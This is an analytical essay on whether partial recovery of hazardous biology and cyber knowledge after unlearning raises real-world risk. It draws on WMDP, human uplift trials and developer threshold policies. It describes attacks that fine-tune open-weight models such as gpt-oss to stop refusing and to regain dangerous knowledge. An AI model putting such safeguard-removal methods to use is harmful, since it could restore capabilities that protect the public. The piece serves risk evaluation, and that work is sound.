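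WMDP isn't designed to weight the steps this way. In the first release, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (65%) concerned building an attack tool and finding weaknesses, while only 21 (1%) concerned reconnaissance, or gathering information about a target. Li and colleagues deliberately focused on the stage they considered most difficult. This makes sense for a general proxy, but the overall score would differ by less than one percentage point between an attack on the unlearned model that restored everything it knew about reconnaissance and one that restored none of it.

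The public WMDP test deliberately leaves out the rarest biological facts. Li and colleagues checked it against the questions they had withheld, but that check did not include a recovery attack. The public score would overstate the recovery of the most dangerous knowledge if common facts return more easily than rare ones, and understate it if rare facts return more easily. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

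### When a small recovery matters

An attack that restored a tenth of the gap in the Llama model would raise its score from 28% to about 32.5%, or from 4% to 10% after correcting for guessing. By most papers' standards, the model would have successfully resisted the attack. The table shows how the same small gain would affect the ten-step chain under different assumptions. The last row assumes that one of the few restored facts is exactly what the person needs.

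| What the person has besides the model | Success before the attack | Success after it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Sources that supply half of the steps | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Sources that supply 90% of the steps | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| The same, with a practical step that succeeds 1% of the time | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| Everything except one fact, which the attack restores | 0% | 100% |

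For a novice with few other resources, a small recovery is harmless if the task's steps are largely independent. It is also nearly harmless in absolute terms, whoever the user is, if the task has a practical barrier that the model can't help with. For a person with good sources and some training, the same recovery adds more than two points, and it could be decisive if the restored facts are rare.

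A small recovery could also increase harm without giving anyone uplift. Sandbrink points out that if AI assistants make a laboratory task seem more achievable, more people might attempt it, and one of them might succeed. If news that a model had recovered hazardous knowledge doubled the number of attempts, and each attempt was as likely to succeed as before, the expected number of successes would double.

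## What do measurements of real uplift say about how much is enough?

The chances of success in the ten-step example were invented, but trials with real people can measure them. The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found little benefit from AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

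The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

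Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift is therefore −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +7.

AI users did somewhat better on parts of the work. 68.8% of them succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger proportion of AI users also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the interval is also compatible with none.

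The trial was too small to detect uplift reliably at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI users to complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

### What the result implies for partial recovery

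The models in this trial had not undergone unlearning. If they raised these novices' chance of success by at most about 7 percentage points, the same models should not raise it more after unlearning and partial recovery of their hazardous knowledge. Most recovery experiments use much weaker models, such as Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. Even an attack that restored all of Zephyr's hazardous knowledge would probably have made little difference to these novices in this laboratory.

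But the trial can't show how much uplift a 57% recovery would restore. That would require dividing the uplift that returned by the uplift that unlearning removed, and in this trial there may have been no uplift to remove. The share of the gap has a similar problem when unlearning barely lowers a score, because the divisor is then close to zero.

The result may also not hold for newer models. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task (assembling pieces of DNA). Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models released since then make far fewer such errors.

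Trained users might also get more out of the same models. The participants had only four hours of training, 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship between AI use and success. This evidence is weak because people who were struggling may have asked more questions. It also concerns how much people used the models rather than how much knowledge the models had.

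METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published one trial author's reflections on the trial (METR, 2026). He thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. They could underestimate the effects because people may learn to use the models better and other developers may need months to build useful tools around them. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

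### Larger gains on written tasks

AI helped novices much more when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The abstract's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, and experts with only the internet scored 22.2%.

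The exception was a long virology task, in which AI users scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that describes the method. They suspect this removed most of the AI users' advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. That fits the earlier point that uplift depends on what other resources a person has. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

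The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to several models averaged 25.3%. So even if an attack restores a model's score, a novice may be unable to use all the recovered knowledge.

These results relate a model's score to a person's score on the same questions, but they don't show how either score relates to success in a laboratory. The two trials used different people and tasks, so comparing them can't provide a rate for converting scores into laboratory success.

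### Anthropic's trials and numerical cut-offs

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. Anthropic described the trial in the May 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

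The table also shows how many of 33 written questions about biological weapons each model answered better than experts did. The uplift ratio for Sonnet 3.7 comes from an earlier round that Deloitte regraded.

| Model | Average plan score | Uplift as a ratio | Uplift, points | Questions answered better than experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (internet only) | 25% | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 1.53 | – | 18 of 33 |
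| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 | 17 of 33 |

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of at least 5, or a gain of at least 80 points, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close that Anthropic could not rule out a dangerous level of help, so it released the model with stronger protections. All the participants' plans still contained critical failures.

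That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reports averages of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If ±13% is the standard deviation among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the margin of error on each average, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial couldn't establish whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

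No model could have reached either of the upper cut-offs, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would have given a ratio of only 4 and a gain of 75 points. Once the control group's score is known, a developer should check that a cut-off can still be reached.

The last column gives a reason for caution about predicting uplift from knowledge scores. The three models did almost equally well on the written questions, but Opus 4 raised users' plan scores by more than twice as many points as Sonnet 4. Anthropic's long virology tasks, which required a model to design a workflow and write protocols, ranked the three models in the same order as the uplift trial. Procedural tests may therefore predict uplift better than questions about facts. But this comparison covers only three models, Anthropic considers the grading of the written questions unreliable, and the Sonnet 4 group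 used an earlier version that was probably less capable.

According to later cards, Anthropic also ran a virology uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.5 at the next safety level, which covers help to state weapons programmes, and an uplift trial in creative biology for Claude Opus 4.6.

### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic now defines its main chemical and biological thresholds in words. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) defines a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's policy, gives a fuller definition of CB-1 that also covers obtaining and deploying a weapon and requires "serious potential for catastrophic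 damages".

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model meets CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as the previous model, and limited Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, to vetted users. In July, it had also treated Claude Opus 5 as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2.

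Whether a model meets a threshold stated in words depends partly on how the developer words it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the revised one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could help such a team a good deal without being able to replace its best specialist. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 also points out that the CB-2 judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Outsiders would find these harder to repeat than an automated test.

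CB-1 is useful for deciding which safeguards to put around a model on a company's own servers. It is harder to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards, leaving unlearning to provide the protection. The relevant test would be whether the attacked model still meets CB-1, and no particular share of recovered knowledge corresponds to that threshold. If the original model never met CB-1, restoring all of its former knowledge would not make it do so, though an attacker who also taught it new material might.

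### Comparing a tampered model with what is already available

OpenAI used a different standard when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the company's "High" level of biological or cyber capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

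*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the developers of gpt-oss attacked their own model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to use a web browser, then trained it further on biology. The training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP would no longer be a fair test of the resulting model.

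On one of four biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. It scored lower than o3 on the other three. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the attack. The main exception was a test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, on which gpt-oss did significantly better than other open models both before and after the attack. On a separate set of tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the attacked model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

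The researchers attacked only gpt-oss, so the comparison was unequal. They acknowledge that this underestimates what its rivals could do in the worst case, so the true advantage of gpt-oss may be smaller than measured. The study also had no human participants. It compared models on tests that stand in for uplift, and the results from Anthropic's three models suggest that such tests can be poor substitutes.

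By this standard, a developer would have to reject even a small recovery if it made the attacked model clearly better than anything already available. For a fair comparison, the developer would need to attack the rival models as hard as the new one. The answer also depends on when the comparison is made. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025.

### The experiment nobody has reported

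None of these trials gave people the same model at several levels of restored knowledge. Anthropic's comparison of three models comes closest, but those models also differ in reasoning, writing and tool use.

A direct test would give the same task to four groups. One would use the original model, one the unlearned model, one a version with about half of its lost knowledge restored, and one no model. Everyone would have the same internet access, and participants with a model wouldn't know which version they had. To answer the same question without creating a hazard, researchers could make the model forget an ordinary laboratory procedure instead of a dangerous one.

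Comparing the original model with no model would show whether there is any uplift to remove. If there is, comparing the unlearned and half-restored models would show how much help the attack restored. Adding groups that use models with a quarter and three-quarters of the knowledge recovered could then show whether help rises in proportion to knowledge or mostly near full recovery, as it does in a chain of steps.

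The number of people needed depends mainly on the outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The first two rows below apply this formula to rates from the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the first row assumes a doubling. The third row uses a similar formula for average scores and takes Anthropic's ±13% as the spread among participants. The last column assumes that the half-restored model gives half the original model's uplift and the unlearned model gives none.

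| Outcome | Without a model | With the original model | People per group, original against no model | People per group, half-restored against unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 | 1,090 |
| Growing cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% | 200 | 830 |
| Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 4 | 9 |

An experiment with four groups would need about 3,300 people if it used the cell-growing task, more than 20 times as many as Hong and colleagues had, but 36 might be enough if it used graded plans. If Anthropic's ±13% is instead the margin of error on the average, the experiment with plans would need about twice as many people, which is still manageable. It therefore makes sense to start with written plans for a harmless procedure and a model known to help with such plans.

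The written experiment would still not show whether the difference also appears in a laboratory. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Letting existing participants use one more model adds little to the cost, but testing each version on a separate group means recruiting more people.

### Three ways to set a limit

The human trials don't support any particular limit on the share of lost accuracy that an attack may restore. A fixed limit, such as 20% for any tested attack, would be the easiest to apply. A developer could check it before release without recruiting participants, and it directly tests whether the unlearning holds. But a weak model that regained all of its very limited knowledge would fail, while a strong one that was already helpful after regaining 15% might pass. A developer could also pass more easily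 by removing less knowledge in the first place.

An absolute score avoids that loophole because it also counts the knowledge that unlearning left in place. Anthropic used such scores in 2025. On its long virology tasks, it treated a score below 50% as reassuring, one above 80% as a sign of dangerous capability, and anything in between as a reason for more tests. Two cut-offs are sensible when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins.

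Test scores are only weakly linked to what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic set its limit on a virology test at the experts' average, 22.1%, and even Sonnet 3.7 scored above it, although its users' plans were only 1.53 times as good as the internet group's. Scoring above experts is therefore weak evidence that a model makes a novice dangerous. A low score is more useful, particularly on procedural tasks, because a model that can't complete the steps itself is less likely to guide someone else through them. But it doesn't prove that the model is safe in the hands of experts, who may need only one missing fact.

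Measured uplift is the closest measure of what the limit is meant to control, because it includes the effects of the user's mistakes, the model's mistakes and whatever else the person can find. Measuring it is slow and expensive, and the result applies only to people and tasks like those in the trial. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether developers are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. Nobody can do that for weights that people have already downloaded, so trials of open-weight models would have to come before release.

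A developer who sets an uplift limit also has to decide what counts as passing. If a trial passes whenever it fails to find uplift above the limit, a developer could pass by running a trial too small to find anything. Requiring the whole interval to fall below the limit prevents this. Hong and colleagues measured an uplift below zero, but their interval reaches about 7 percentage points, so their trial would not pass with a limit of 5 points. If the true uplift were zero and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without the models, a trial would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

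For a model with downloadable weights, the most practical limit at present is probably an absolute score on procedural tasks after the strongest attack the developer can manage. The developer should compare that score with the scores of the best available open models after an equally strong attack. If the new model scores clearly higher, a human trial before release is worth the delay, and participants should use the attacked version.
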